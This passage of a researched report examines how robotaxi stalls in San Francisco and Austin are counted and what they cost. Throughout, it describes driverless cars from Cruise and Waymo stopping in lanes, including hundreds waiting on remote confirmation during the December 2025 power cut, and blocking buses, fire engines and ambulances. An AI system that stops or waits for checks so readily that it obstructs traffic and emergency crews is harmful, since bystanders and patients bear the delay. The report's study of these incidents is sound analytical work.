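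The same incident can also appear twice. Fire department staff marked one early report, from June 2022, as a duplicate. Merging lists from different sources by date can also create duplicates. The SFMTA dates an encounter at a fire on Hayes Street, where firefighters broke a Cruise car's window, to January 21, 2023, while Mission Local dates what appears to be the same encounter to January 22.

The SFMTA tried to remove duplicates from the 92 stops, which it calls "unique incidents", but one incident can involve several cars. In 15% of the reported cases, people saw a cluster of Cruise cars. If each cluster had contained five cars, as one on Mission Street did, the 92 incidents would have involved about 148 cars. The CPUC's stoppage reports now list each car separately, so researchers can't compare the two counts without adjusting for clusters.

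The number of reports also depends on how much attention robotaxis are getting. Mission Local published more than a dozen of the fire department's reports on May 1, 2023, the department introduced its special form five weeks later, and the CPUC voted on expansion in August. Each of these could have made firefighters more likely to file a report. The SFMTA told the CPUC in 2023 that general complaints from the public had also increased significantly. Cruise's fleet was growing as well, and had reached 390 cars by July. More cars would produce more stalls even without more attention, and no one can separate the two effects using the reports alone.

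Unusual days distort the count further. The fire department's highest daily total was four reports, on March 21, 2023, when a windstorm brought down a record number of trees. Crews were on the street all day, in conditions that robotaxis handled badly. Those reports are good evidence of how robotaxis perform in a storm, but they provide little evidence about ordinary days.

### What the companies said

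Cruise defended its cars' stops as an appropriate and safe response. The SFMTA replied that a stop that avoids an imminent crash isn't evidence of safe driving if the car created the risk. Even when stopping is the safest choice at that moment, it can hold up a bus for 20 minutes.

At a CPUC meeting in August 2023, Cruise reported 177 retrievals, with an average response time of 14 minutes. The city objected that Cruise had not explained its method. Cruise might have started timing when the car stopped, or only when somebody decided that staff had to fetch it. If remote assistants tried to help a car for 20 minutes before sending someone, who took another 14 minutes to arrive, Cruise could report a response time of either 34 minutes or 14.

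The companies could have settled much of this by sharing their logs. The SFMTA asked Cruise to discuss the incidents that had delayed transit, but Cruise declined to meet about them in detail. Cruise and Waymo also redacted most of their detailed operating data, including the mileage the city needed to calculate a rate.

Waymo appeared in few of the reports from 2022. The city drew no firm conclusion from this, because Waymo may have driven fewer miles without a driver. In their *Joint Opening Comments SFMTA SFCTA Ruling on Development of New Data Standards* (2023), the two transportation agencies supported monthly reports of unplanned stops to the state, which would have made it easier to compare companies.

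### One count, three rates

Without reliable mileage, the 92 stops can produce very different rates, and the city's own documents contain two possible denominators. The August 2023 motion says that Cruise drove nearly all of its first million driverless miles in San Francisco. The October 2023 presentation gives 7 million driverless miles in the city for the year to November 2022, based on Cruise's and Waymo's reports to the DMV and the assumption that they drove all of those miles in San Francisco.

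| Mileage used | Stops per million miles | Miles per stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million (Cruise's first driverless miles) | 92 | 10,900 |
| 4.2 million (217 days' share of 7 million) | 22 | 45,000 |
| 7 million (the whole year) | 13 | 76,000 |

The middle row adjusts the annual figure to the 217 days over which the city collected the 92 reports. The highest rate is seven times the lowest, although every row uses the same number of stops.

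None of the three is very satisfactory. The first uses only Cruise's miles, though a few of the stops involved Waymo cars, and the million miles don't cover the same months as the reports. The third divides seven months of stops by twelve months of driving.

The 7 million miles probably include miles with a test driver on board, and if so, the lower two rates are too low. Cruise published a safety record for its first million driverless miles in April 2023, and by that October Cruise and Waymo each claimed about 5 million. Even if Waymo had driven all of its 5 million by November 2022, the two companies together would have driven fewer than 7 million driverless miles by then.

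All three rates also leave out stalls that nobody reported. If people reported only one stall in five, the true rates would be five times as high. Accurate mileage would not correct for the missing stalls, so the city needed better data from the companies on both mileage and stalls.

### The 2025 permitting framework

The SFCTA tried to design a system that would use such data. On September 30, 2025, its board voted 9–0, with two members absent, for the *Resolution Approving the Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle Permitting Framework*. The framework is only a proposal for state regulators.

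A company would first test with a driver, then run a driverless pilot without fares, and then move through three commercial phases. Each driverless phase would relax some restrictions. In the pilot, a company could run 50 cars for every 250,000 residents, or about 170 in San Francisco. The cars could operate in the evening, at up to 25 mph and mainly in low-density areas. In the last phase, the company could run 20 times as many cars, at any hour and almost anywhere.

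To advance, the company would have to drive a minimum distance and stay below limits on crashes, injuries, deaths, obstruction of first responders, unplanned stops and retrievals. The SFCTA expresses the limits as events per 100 million miles. The table converts three of them into the average distance between events that a fleet must exceed.

| To enter this phase | Stops over 2 minutes | Stops over 15 minutes | Retrievals |
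|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless pilot | 200 miles | 2,000 miles | 14,300 miles |
| Commercial phase 1 | 600 miles | 5,900 miles | 33,300 miles |
| Commercial phase 2 | 4,000 miles | 40,000 miles | 250,000 miles |
| Commercial phase 3 | 8,000 miles | 76,900 miles | 500,000 miles |

The limits tighten as fleets grow, which should keep stuck cars from filling the streets. The SFCTA says they amount to roughly ten stops a day of more than two minutes, one stop a day of more than 15 minutes, and one retrieval a week. A company that exceeded a limit could have to return to an earlier phase or lose its permit, though the regulator would decide each case in context.

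The framework defines an unplanned stop as one where a car stays stopped in a travel lane when conditions require traffic to flow. Unlike the CPUC's stoppage event, an unplanned stop counts even if the car doesn't need outside help. This difference matters in the five test cases.

| Case | San Francisco's fire department reports | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| A: 12 minutes, ended by advice | No | Stop over 2 minutes |
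| B: 40 minutes, ended by retrieval | No | Stop over 2 minutes, stop over 15 minutes, and retrieval |
| C: fire engine held up for four minutes | Yes, if the crew files a report | Stop over 2 minutes, and obstruction if the crew reports it |
| D: stopped car hit from behind | Only if the car affects a crew's work | Collision, plus the stop if it is long enough |
| E: two other vehicles collide | Only if the car affects a crew's work | The stop alone, if it is long enough |

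San Francisco's general database could include any of the five cases if somebody reported it. The framework would count Cases A, B and C without relying on a witness, though only the fire crew could add the obstruction in Case C. It wouldn't treat Case E as a robotaxi collision, because its definition requires the robotaxi to be involved in the impact. The SFMTA had warned about this gap in January 2023, giving the example of a cyclist who has to leave a blocked bike lane and is hit by another vehicle.

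The two time limits are a crude measure of obstruction because a 16-minute stop counts the same as a three-hour one. In 2023, the SFMTA had proposed a measure that avoids this problem: the total minutes that stalled cars obstruct lanes, divided by driverless mileage. The framework doesn't limit that total, but its reporting form includes each stop's length in seconds, so a regulator could still calculate it.

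### Which figures are simulated

The framework's limits on crashes, injuries and deaths come from national averages for human drivers in 2022. SFCTA staff developed the limits on stops and retrievals with advice from outside experts, including the engineers Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman. The staff call the standards placeholders that would need further work for a real system.

To show how the system might work, the staff simulated an invented company called Omicron from 2022 to 2032. Over that period, Omicron drove 220 million driverless miles and had 22,007 unplanned stops over two minutes, 161 stops over 15 minutes and 35 retrievals. These simulated figures are not evidence of any real company's performance.

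The simulation does illustrate an advantage of counting stops, which are frequent enough to reveal a problem before a fleet has driven the many millions of miles needed to measure serious crashes. In its first three months without a driver, Omicron drives about 309,000 miles and has one collision that damages property. That one collision puts its collision rate at more than twice the limit, and the regulator places Omicron on provisional status. In the same period it has 63 stops longer than two minutes, so one more or one fewer would hardly change the stop rate.

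Stops also delay Omicron's entry into the last commercial phase. It could otherwise have entered in October 2025, but its rate of stops over two minutes doesn't fall below the limit until 2027.

It is unclear whether the limits are realistic. The staff based the stop rates for Omicron, the simulated company, on local incident records, news stories and social media, so the simulation probably leaves out stops that those sources missed. In its first driverless months, Omicron has one stop over two minutes every 4,900 miles. Zoox's CPUC files imply a stoppage every 123 miles, about 40 times as often.

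That comparison is inexact because some of Zoox's cars may have been at the curb, where they wouldn't count under the framework. Still, a difference this large suggests that witness-based records miss most short stops.

Whether a company meets the framework's limits on stops over two minutes depends heavily on who counts the stops. A company with 92 stops per million miles, the highest rate derived from San Francisco's reports in 2022, would meet the strictest limit. At the rate in Zoox's own files, it would fail even the most lenient one. A regulator that applied these limits to witness reports would therefore pass almost any company, but might pass none if it used company logs.

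### Austin's public log

Austin's transportation department keeps a log of autonomous vehicle incidents, described on the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page. Staff collect reports from other city departments and 311 requests, and update a public dashboard every Monday. They don't check whether the reports are accurate. They also leave out incidents described only on social media, although San Francisco included those.

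The log had 231 entries when the Dallas Observer reported on it earlier in 2026. The Austin Chronicle, reporting on an April 29 council committee meeting, put the total since 2023 at 248. The entries cover several companies and include collisions, near misses, stalled vehicles and cars that didn't follow police directions.

The published figures don't make clear what share of the entries were blockages. The Dallas Observer reports that nearly a third are labeled "safety issue", and that dozens involve cars that blocked traffic, failed to stop for a school bus or ignored the police. A stall could fit more than one of these descriptions.

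Even the full dashboard might not give a reliable share, because the labels overlap. Axios' *Austin emergency officials grapple with autonomous vehicles* (2023) reports that driverless cars got in the way of Austin fire engines on September 20 and 24, and that the city logged both as "near misses". A count of only the entries about blocked traffic would leave them out. It would be safer to read each description and apply one definition of a stall throughout.

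Other entries couldn't reasonably be counted as stalls. Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024) counted 19 reports about Waymo. They included a car that partly blocked an intersection near the university and kept an escorted bus from passing, but residents had also complained about cars idling on neighborhood streets all night, which may be annoying without obstructing a lane.

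It is also unclear what should count as one incident. On March 1, 2026, while emergency crews were responding to a mass shooting, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance, and four or five other Waymo cars were later stopped at a nearby intersection. Depending on the counting rule, that is one incident, two, or as many as six.

The log is incomplete. Dallas Observer (2026) counted 31 new entries in 2026 by about May, or six to eight a month. Government Technology reported that Waymo, with about 200 cars in Austin, had filed 60 federal crash reports between June and mid-February, or about seven a month for one company's crashes alone. If the city had heard about all of those crashes as well as the stalls and near misses, its log would have grown much faster.

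This may be partly because people don't call the city after a minor bump. They have even less reason to call about a robotaxi that blocks a lane for three minutes and then leaves. The log also lacks mileage, so the rise in entries since 2023 can't show whether the cars have become better or worse.

It has still been useful for finding recurring problems. A police lieutenant told the April meeting that the department had noticed as early as July 2023 that driverless cars struggled when people were directing traffic. Staff pass reports on to the companies, and a handful of similar reports can be enough to prompt a correction, even if nobody knows how often the problem occurs.

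### Other cities, and what they can require

Phoenix, Los Angeles and Atlanta, where Waymo also operates, don't seem to publish comparable logs, though they may keep internal ones. San Antonio told The Texas Tribune (2026) about its training and guidance for first responders, while Houston didn't answer.

In California, the DMV and the CPUC control robotaxi permits, so San Francisco and Los Angeles can't require a company to report stalled cars or keep stalls below a limit before it expands. The cities can ask state regulators to impose these conditions, and in an emergency they can order cars out of an area.

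San Francisco could do little through traffic enforcement in 2023. Apart from red-light camera tickets, citations for moving violations were designed for a human driver who could sign them. An officer could leave a parking ticket on a robotaxi's windshield, but the ticket wouldn't show how long the car had been stuck or why. The notices of noncompliance introduced in July 2026 address the lack of a driver but don't create a duty to report stalls to the city.

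Texas law restricts cities more explicitly. Senate Bill 2205, passed in 2017, bars them from imposing "a franchise or other regulation" related to the operation of automated vehicles. A local rule requiring companies to report every stall would probably violate it. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, puts the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles in charge of authorizing driverless cars and lets it suspend or revoke a company's authorization.

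Driverless cars must obey Texas traffic laws. Austin's school district had issued at least 25 citations to Waymo since August 2025 for passing stopped school buses. For most other things, the city relies on companies to cooperate. Officials expected them to keep their cars about 1,000 feet from major emergency scenes, but Waymo closed off a much smaller area after the March shooting. Waymo later gave officials a confidential account of what happened and didn't send anyone to the April meeting.

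Austin wants faster closures around emergencies, better access to company data and a clearer way to cite violations. Federal law may affect how much of this it can get. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which Congress was considering that spring, would require companies to report more data but could also limit what states and cities may regulate.

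## The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic signals went dark, and many Waymo cars stopped in travel lanes and intersections. Waymo and the city later published figures for roughly the same hours, so readers can compare the different ways of counting on a single event.

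### From noon to the next morning

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes also requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. Waymo told the CPUC in a written reply on January 30, 2026 that a car usually keeps driving while it waits for advice, but at a dark signal it stays stopped until somebody answers. Waymo's lawyer, Jack Stoddard, said the company had deliberately set the software to request confirmation readily during the early stages of deployment, according to the CPUC's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026) of a January 9 hearing. He said this approach had worked in smaller outages.

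Some traffic signals were dark by noon. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours, but the city recorded at least one early problem. Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic so that more fire engines could get in, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Waymo started calling some cars back at about 3 p.m., but only because its own facilities had lost power.

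At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above the usual level, and the agents fell behind. Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose Waymo's roughly 70 on-duty agents worldwide handled only these requests and took 30 seconds on each. They could answer 140 a minute. If the cars sent 160 a minute, 300 cars would be waiting after 15 minutes, and a new request would wait more than two minutes for an agent. The 30 seconds and the 160 requests are invented, since Waymo has not published the real figures.

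Lost connections may have lengthened some of the waits. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which the cars need to reach the agents. Waymo's account mentions only the number of requests.

At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response program, later told city supervisors that the company had not immediately canceled trips in progress because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie had also called the company and asked it to take the cars off the road immediately.

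Cars remained on the streets for a time after Waymo suspended service. The company told them to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the service had officially stopped. Waymo resumed service the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

### What Waymo and the city counted

Waymo has disclosed four main figures, each with its own definition:

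- **Cars:** 829 operated in the outage area for at least part of the time between noon and 11 p.m.
- **Dark signals:** the fleet crossed more than 7,000 on the Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).
- **Stoppage events:** 1,593 in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m., each lasting at least two minutes.
- **Stops that ended without retrieval:** over 96% of the 1,593. In these cases, the car drove on autonomously.

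The 1,593 stops average about two per car. SFCTA staff confused stops with cars when they wrote of "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" in their summary of a city hearing in March. Waymo says some of the stops were waits in ordinary traffic rather than at dark signals. It keeps its normal stoppage figures confidential, so nobody outside the company can compare the total with a typical Saturday.

In the remaining stops, just under 4%, Waymo retrieved the car. The SFMTA calculated that there could have been as many as 64 retrievals, and the SFCTA summary gives at least 63. Some of these cars had parked out of the flow of traffic before Waymo collected them.

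Waymo and the city disagree about the effect on emergency crews. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city documented at least four. At the January hearing, Stoddard also mentioned a small number of stops "of short duration" in front of first responder vehicles. The fire department's records list three incidents in which Waymo cars hindered its crews, including the one at the substation. In another, a disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

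City dispatchers called Waymo's first responder hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One employee spent 53 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. The hotline had also failed during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls without an effective response and the mayor had to text the company.

The SFMTA's log lists 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Staff compiled it from 311 and 911 calls and from reports by the fire department and transit operators. They merged repeated calls about the same incident and left out complaints without a specific location. They say the log misses many transit delays because employees were busy keeping the buses and trains running.

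Waymo's reply to the CPUC omits two important figures: how many crashes its cars were in and how long the stops lasted. Of these, the commission had asked only for the durations. Waymo's representatives also declined to give the durations to the city in March.

### The same event in five counts

The table shows how many entries the power cut would produce under each definition, assuming all the cars were in commercial service under a deployment permit.

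| Count | Entries | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Federal crash report | None for the stops alone | Inferred: a stop without a collision isn't reportable. The number of collisions is unknown. |
| Disengagement | None | Inferred: deployed cars were exempt. |
| Stoppage event of two minutes or more | 1,593 | Waymo's count, noon to 11 p.m. |
| Vehicle immobilization, if the 2026 rule had applied | About 4 to 63 | Inferred from the retrievals and the cars that first responders moved. |
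| City log | 42 | The SFMTA's count, 2 p.m. to midnight. |

The upper figure for immobilizations assumes that all 63 retrieved cars had stopped in a travel lane, which Waymo's answer rules out. The lower figure assumes that first responders drove the four cars they moved and that none of the other retrieved cars was in a lane. The true number is probably between the two.

Even if the cars had been test cars, they would have added few disengagements, because only the retrievals could have counted. None would have been published, because the period covered by the last annual reports ended three weeks before the power cut.

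Counting only retrieved cars would therefore have captured at most 4% of the stops. The other 1,530 stops lasted at least two minutes each, or at least 51 hours in total. The 63 retrieved cars would have had to be stopped for an average of 49 minutes to match that minimum. Some of the 51 hours were ordinary waits in traffic, but many stops may have lasted much longer than two minutes.

The count is low because most of these cars could still drive, and did so without anyone having to fetch them. The main failure was that Waymo couldn't answer the cars' requests fast enough.

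The California State Assembly paper uses the power cut as an example of vehicle immobilization. It adds that the cars "ultimately completed their trips and returned to their depot". If most of the stops ended that way, they don't meet the DMV's definition of immobilization.

The stop that delayed the ambulance would count as an immobilization only if someone retrieved the Waymo car or drove it away. City staff asked for a field team to move it, but the SFMTA doesn't say how the car left.

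Waymo's stoppage count shows the scale of the problem much better than the city log does, but it doesn't show which stops did any harm. The log has only one entry for every 38 stoppage events, partly because one entry can cover several cars, but it contains details that Waymo's total lacks. About a fifth of the entries mention emergency services, a quarter involve more than one robotaxi, and seven describe Waymo cars blocking the city's transit vehicles. The log also covers the previous Saturday as a baseline, so it can at least show that the day was abnormal.

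### Did stopping prevent collisions?

Waymo says its cars wait for confirmation so that they don't enter an intersection when they shouldn't. That is a reasonable concern at a busy junction without signals, where other drivers may not take turns. At the March hearing, its representative Michael Magee also cited data showing that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco. That figure covers Waymo's driving in general, so it can't show whether waiting at dark signals prevented any crashes.

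The 7,000 crossings that Waymo says its cars made successfully don't settle the question either. Even if none led to a crash, the true crash rate could be as high as about one in 2,300 crossings, at the 95% confidence level. Waymo also hasn't said how many of the crossings followed a confirmation.

Waymo has not published how often an agent told a car not to go, which would be a more useful figure. If the agents approved almost every request, the checks probably prevented few collisions, and most of the waiting achieved little. Frequent refusals would make the defense much stronger.

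Some of the stops created a collision risk. Fortune reports that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and forced other drivers to swerve around them. Case E begins the same way, and two other vehicles then collide while avoiding the robotaxi. The defense is stronger for a car waiting at the stop line than for one stopped in the middle of an intersection.

Waymo could also have told its cars to park sooner, as it eventually did, rather than sending them across or leaving them in the road. Philip Koopman, an engineer who advised the SFCTA, called the episode a failure of operational management and said Waymo should have suspended service earlier, according to The Business Journal (2025). Waymo has called the outage a novel challenge, but Jeffrey Tumlin, a former director of the SFMTA, told KQED that the city had been asking robotaxi companies about such situations for six years.

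Tesla's representative told the CPUC that the company's cars, which have a human in the driver's seat, continued their rides without interruption. This suggests that cars could get through the dark junctions, but it doesn't show how safely they did so. The representative didn't say how many Tesla cars were on the road.

Waymo has since changed the procedure. Staff can now mark an area as blacked out, and cars in a regional outage no longer need to request help at dark signals, product director Chinmay Jain told Wang (*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). An internal alert also warns staff when these requests suddenly increase. At the March hearing, the company said it had given its hotline staff more training and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

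The software change weakens the claim that the cars needed to wait, but doesn't refute it. Waymo may have concluded that most of the checks were unnecessary. Or a car may be able to cross safely without a check only because it now has information that the power is out across the area. In that case, waiting for a check was sensible at a single dark signal and became a problem only when hundreds of cars did it at once.

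### What regulators did next

Two days after the power cut, the CPUC said it was looking into the stalls, according to a Reuters report carried by Republic World (2025). At the January hearing, Judge Robert Mason asked whether even a bare count of stopped cars, such as 75, was confidential. Stoddard said it was, because someone could combine it with a map of the dark traffic signals to work out how Waymo was using its fleet.

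Three days later, the judge tightened the rules for such claims, requiring any company that wanted to keep its answers confidential to file a motion and a declaration with enough facts to support it (Mason, 2026, *E-Mail Ruling Party Responses to Questions from January 6, 2026 E-Mail Ruling*). On the day those motions were due, Waymo voluntarily disclosed the 1,593 stops. It said only that it had reviewed the matter further, but the prospect of having to justify the secrecy may have influenced its decision.

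San Francisco's supervisors questioned Waymo at a committee hearing on March 2, 2026. The committee voted to have the matter "heard and filed", according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Land Use and Transportation Committee Meeting Minutes* (2026), and took no further action. The SFCTA is working with neighboring Contra Costa County's transportation authority on federally funded emergency plans and communication protocols.

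The power cut doesn't seem to have changed the DMV's definition of an immobilization. The version the department adopted in April still depended on retrieval or a human driver.

The SFMTA wants the CPUC and the DMV to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet. Companies would have to consult local agencies on these plans, test them in joint exercises, and update them as they add cars or expand into new areas. The CPUC's proposed decision of September 2026 deals with other issues.

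## What a stall costs other people

Stopping is often the right thing for a robotaxi to do. If the software can't determine whether a lane is open or whether someone is lying in the road, driving on could injure a person, while waiting ten seconds barely delays the vehicles behind. But a stop that was right at first can be a mistake ten minutes later. The risk avoided by waiting stays about the same, while each further minute holds up more people, and by then an employee looking through the cameras could often have settled the question.

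Besides driving straight on, a stalled car might be able to pull over to the curb or back up. A stall does avoidable harm if one of these moves was safe and the car didn't make it, or if the company took too long to help.

### Delay to traffic and transit

Shortly after 11 p.m. on September 30, 2022, a Cruise car entered a four-way stop at Carl and Cole Streets without yielding to a light rail train that had already started to move. The car blocked the train for seven minutes, according to San Francisco's (2023) motion to the CPUC against Cruise's expansion. About 140 passengers were on board, so together they lost at least 16 hours. They had to get off the train, and other people were waiting for it down the line.

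According to a study cited in the motion, a 15-minute delay in the city's Market Street Subway causes 2.5 hours of residual delay across the system. Trains in a tunnel can't go around each other, so that ratio is probably too high for buses on an ordinary street.

A worked example shows how bus delays add up. Suppose the robotaxi in Case A stops for 12 minutes on a street too narrow for a bus to pass. The assumptions, all invented, are these:

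- Buses run every eight minutes, and the first one arrives just as the robotaxi stops.
- Each bus has 50 riders on board.
- Another 40 people are waiting for each bus farther along the route.

For every minute a bus is delayed, 90 people each lose a minute. The first bus loses 12 minutes and the second loses four. The table compares this with Case B, in which the car blocks the lane for 40 minutes.

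| | Case A: 12 minutes | Case B: 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First bus | 12 minutes late | 40 minutes late |
| Second bus | 4 | 32 |
| Third bus | 0 | 24 |
| Fourth bus | 0 | 16 |
| Fifth bus | 0 | 8 |
| Total bus delay | 16 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Cost to riders | 24 passenger-hours | 180 passenger-hours |

Case B lasts a little over three times as long as Case A but causes 7.5 times as much total delay for riders, because more buses join the queue. Neither the number of stalls nor their average length would show this difference. In practice, dispatchers would divert some of the buses, and many streets have room to pass. If the first bus got around the robotaxi after two minutes and the second passed freely, the total delay would be only three passenger-hours.

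Delays in large traffic jams are harder to attribute to robotaxis. After the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge on July 4, 2026, about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco, some for so long that their batteries ran out, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home* reports that one driver spent two hours in the jam in the Presidio, a park beside the bridge. But crowds and unplanned road closures also clogged the streets, so the robotaxis didn't cause the whole delay.

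Robotaxis made one traffic jam worse in a way that human drivers might not have. When a Waymo car broke down at Lake and Arguello, other robotaxis lined up behind it instead of driving around it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). A resident said the human drivers behind them slowly realized that the cars weren't moving and overtook them one by one.

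Stalls can also recur at the same spot. Over several days in early March 2026, witnesses in Culver City, near Los Angeles, saw Waymo cars get stuck while turning right at one junction, which forced the traffic behind to merge into other lanes. FOX 11 could not establish the cause (*Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City*). Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move* describes a longer delay, based on one driver's unverified account. She said she was stuck behind two Waymo cars for 50 minutes and finally called the police.

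Few studies seem to measure such delays. *Impact of an Autonomous Shuttle Service on Urban Road Capacity* (2024) comes fairly close. It simulated traffic using the movements of real automated shuttles in Orlando, Florida, and found that the shuttles' low speed can create bottlenecks and reduce traffic flow, but it gives no figure for stalls. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) quotes public comments, including one from a resident who saw driverless cars stop at a green light on Hyde Street while ambulances were trying to pass. Such comments help explain the opposition to robotaxis but can't show how much time people lost.

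### Obstruction of emergency crews

A delay that annoys bus riders can be dangerous when it holds up a fire crew. Darius Luttropp, the deputy fire chief, wrote in his declaration for the city's motion that a fire in San Francisco can double in size in one minute. If it doubled every minute, a fire would grow to 16 times its size during the four minutes that the fire engine in Case C waits. The real effect is usually smaller, because the department sends several vehicles to almost every call. But when a robotaxi blocks one of them, the department often calls a replacement from farther away.

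The fire department reports that Mission Local describes from 2023 include some durations:

- On June 5, a Waymo car kept an engine in its station for more than two minutes during an emergency call.
- Two days later, a driverless car blocked the same engine in the station, and getting the car into manual mode took more than eight minutes.
- On July 14, a Cruise car stood where a truck needed to place its ladder, outside a burning apartment building with people inside. The truck waited 30 seconds, but the car didn't move.
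- On July 26, a Cruise car stopped next to an engine at a fire and stayed for about 30 minutes.

None of the 15 reports attributes an injury to a stopped car, though firefighters may not know how a delay affected a patient they never reached.

The most serious claim is that two stalled Cruise cars delayed an ambulance from leaving with an injured pedestrian, who later died. A driver had hit the pedestrian at 7th and Harrison Streets on August 14, 2023. KTVU's *San Francisco Fire Department says Cruise cars hindered life-saving efforts* attributes the claim to the fire department's incident report. Silicon Republic's *US reports claim Cruise robotaxis delayed ambulance at fatal accident* (2023) quotes a report that placed the cars in the "only open lanes". The hospital was about 2.4 miles away, and the patient died 20 to 30 minutes after arriving, according to TechSpot. Popular Science's *Self-driving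 taxis blocked an ambulance and the patient died* quotes the department as saying the delay "contributed" to the "poor outcome".

Cruise denied that its cars had delayed the ambulance. According to the fire department's account, as TechSpot relays it, the cars had stopped in the right two lanes of a four-lane, one-way street, and a police vehicle in another lane also had to move before the ambulance could leave. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, lists The New York Times' *Driverless Taxis Blocked Ambulance in Fatal Accident, San Francisco Fire Dept. Says* (2023) under a heading that describes Cruise as "initially blamed" and cleared by later reports.

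Video could show whether the ambulance had to wait, and for which vehicle. A firefighter's incident report can't establish whether the wait made any difference to the patient, because that is a medical question. The case is too disputed to count as a death caused by a stall.

The blocking of an ambulance at the Austin mass shooting of March 1, 2026, is better documented, because a bystander filmed it. A Waymo car had stopped sideways in the road while attempting a U-turn, and a police officer reached it about 30 seconds into the video, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* (Natario, 2026) reports that the car blocked the road for more than a minute and that the ambulance turned around. The officer eventually got in and drove the car away.

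Robert Luckritz, the head of the county's emergency medical service, said crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds and he didn't believe the Waymo car had affected any patient's outcome, according to CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*. Waymo said its car had immediately begun the U-turn to clear the way. The stall did little harm, presumably because other crews had already arrived, but the same minute could have mattered a great deal if only one ambulance had been nearby.

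Similar incidents followed later in the year, though their effect on the crews is unclear. In late May, a Waymo car in Dallas partly blocked fire trucks' route to a burning apartment building, according to local media cited by Claims Journal. AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* (2026) reports that on September 14, an empty Waymo car got in the way of an Austin fire engine trying to enter a hotel driveway.

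In its July letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) called the inability to respond properly to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that such scenes are rare edge cases. It also noted that human drivers who impede emergency crews face fines and even jail. The consequences for a robotaxi company are less clear. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reports that NHTSA had not opened an investigation into the pattern of failures by mid-July. A San Francisco supervisor wants the city to fine the companies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026).

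A stalled car can slow emergency crews even when it is far from them. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, warned city leaders that a large number of 911 calls about robotaxis can delay answers to callers whose lives are in danger, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*.

### Collisions around a stationary car

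A stalled robotaxi has no kinetic energy, so the energy in a collision comes from the vehicle that hits it. That energy rises with the square of the vehicle's speed. A car that hits a stalled robotaxi at 65 mph carries almost seven times as much energy as the same car at 25 mph. The argument that a stopped car can do little damage is therefore much stronger on a slow city street than on a freeway.

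Even in the city, vehicles behind a stopped car may not stop in time. On March 21, 2023, a fire crew had just finished clearing a fallen tree on Missouri Street when a Waymo car drove up fast and stopped a few feet from their engine. A second Waymo car swerved at the last minute to avoid the first, then stopped a few feet from the officer in charge, according to his report in the exhibits to San Francisco's motion. The first car was right to stop, but where it stopped put the firefighters at risk from the second.

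Other drivers often run into robotaxis from behind, although the federal crash files don't show whether the robotaxi had stalled or was stopped at a red light. Well-documented crashes like Case E, in which two other vehicles collide while avoiding a stalled robotaxi, are harder to find. Drivers had to swerve around stopped Waymo cars during the December 2025 power cut, so the risk is real, but nobody seems to have measured it.

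### Risk to the passengers

Passengers can usually get out of a stalled robotaxi. Joe Eskenazi, who wrote Mission Local's article on the fire department's reports, told a reader that the passengers in those reports tended to walk away. That is fairly safe on a quiet street but may not be elsewhere.

In November 2026, a Waymo car with two passengers stopped on trolley tracks in San Diego as the crossing gates came down. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, a Bosnian article that relays local television coverage, reports that the passengers got out and the empty car reversed through the lowered gate, breaking the gate and its own rear window. It also reports that nobody was hurt and that a Waymo employee later drove the car away. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* (2026) dates the incident to November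 17 and mentions no contact with a train.

Here moving was clearly better than staying put, and a broken gate was a small price for getting off the tracks.

A stopped car can also expose its passengers to attack. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that vandals attacked a Waymo car and left its passenger helpless and in serious danger. A human driver might be able to drive away. Software that always stops for a person in the road protects pedestrians, but it may let an attacker trap the car by standing in front of it.

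### Human drivers block streets too

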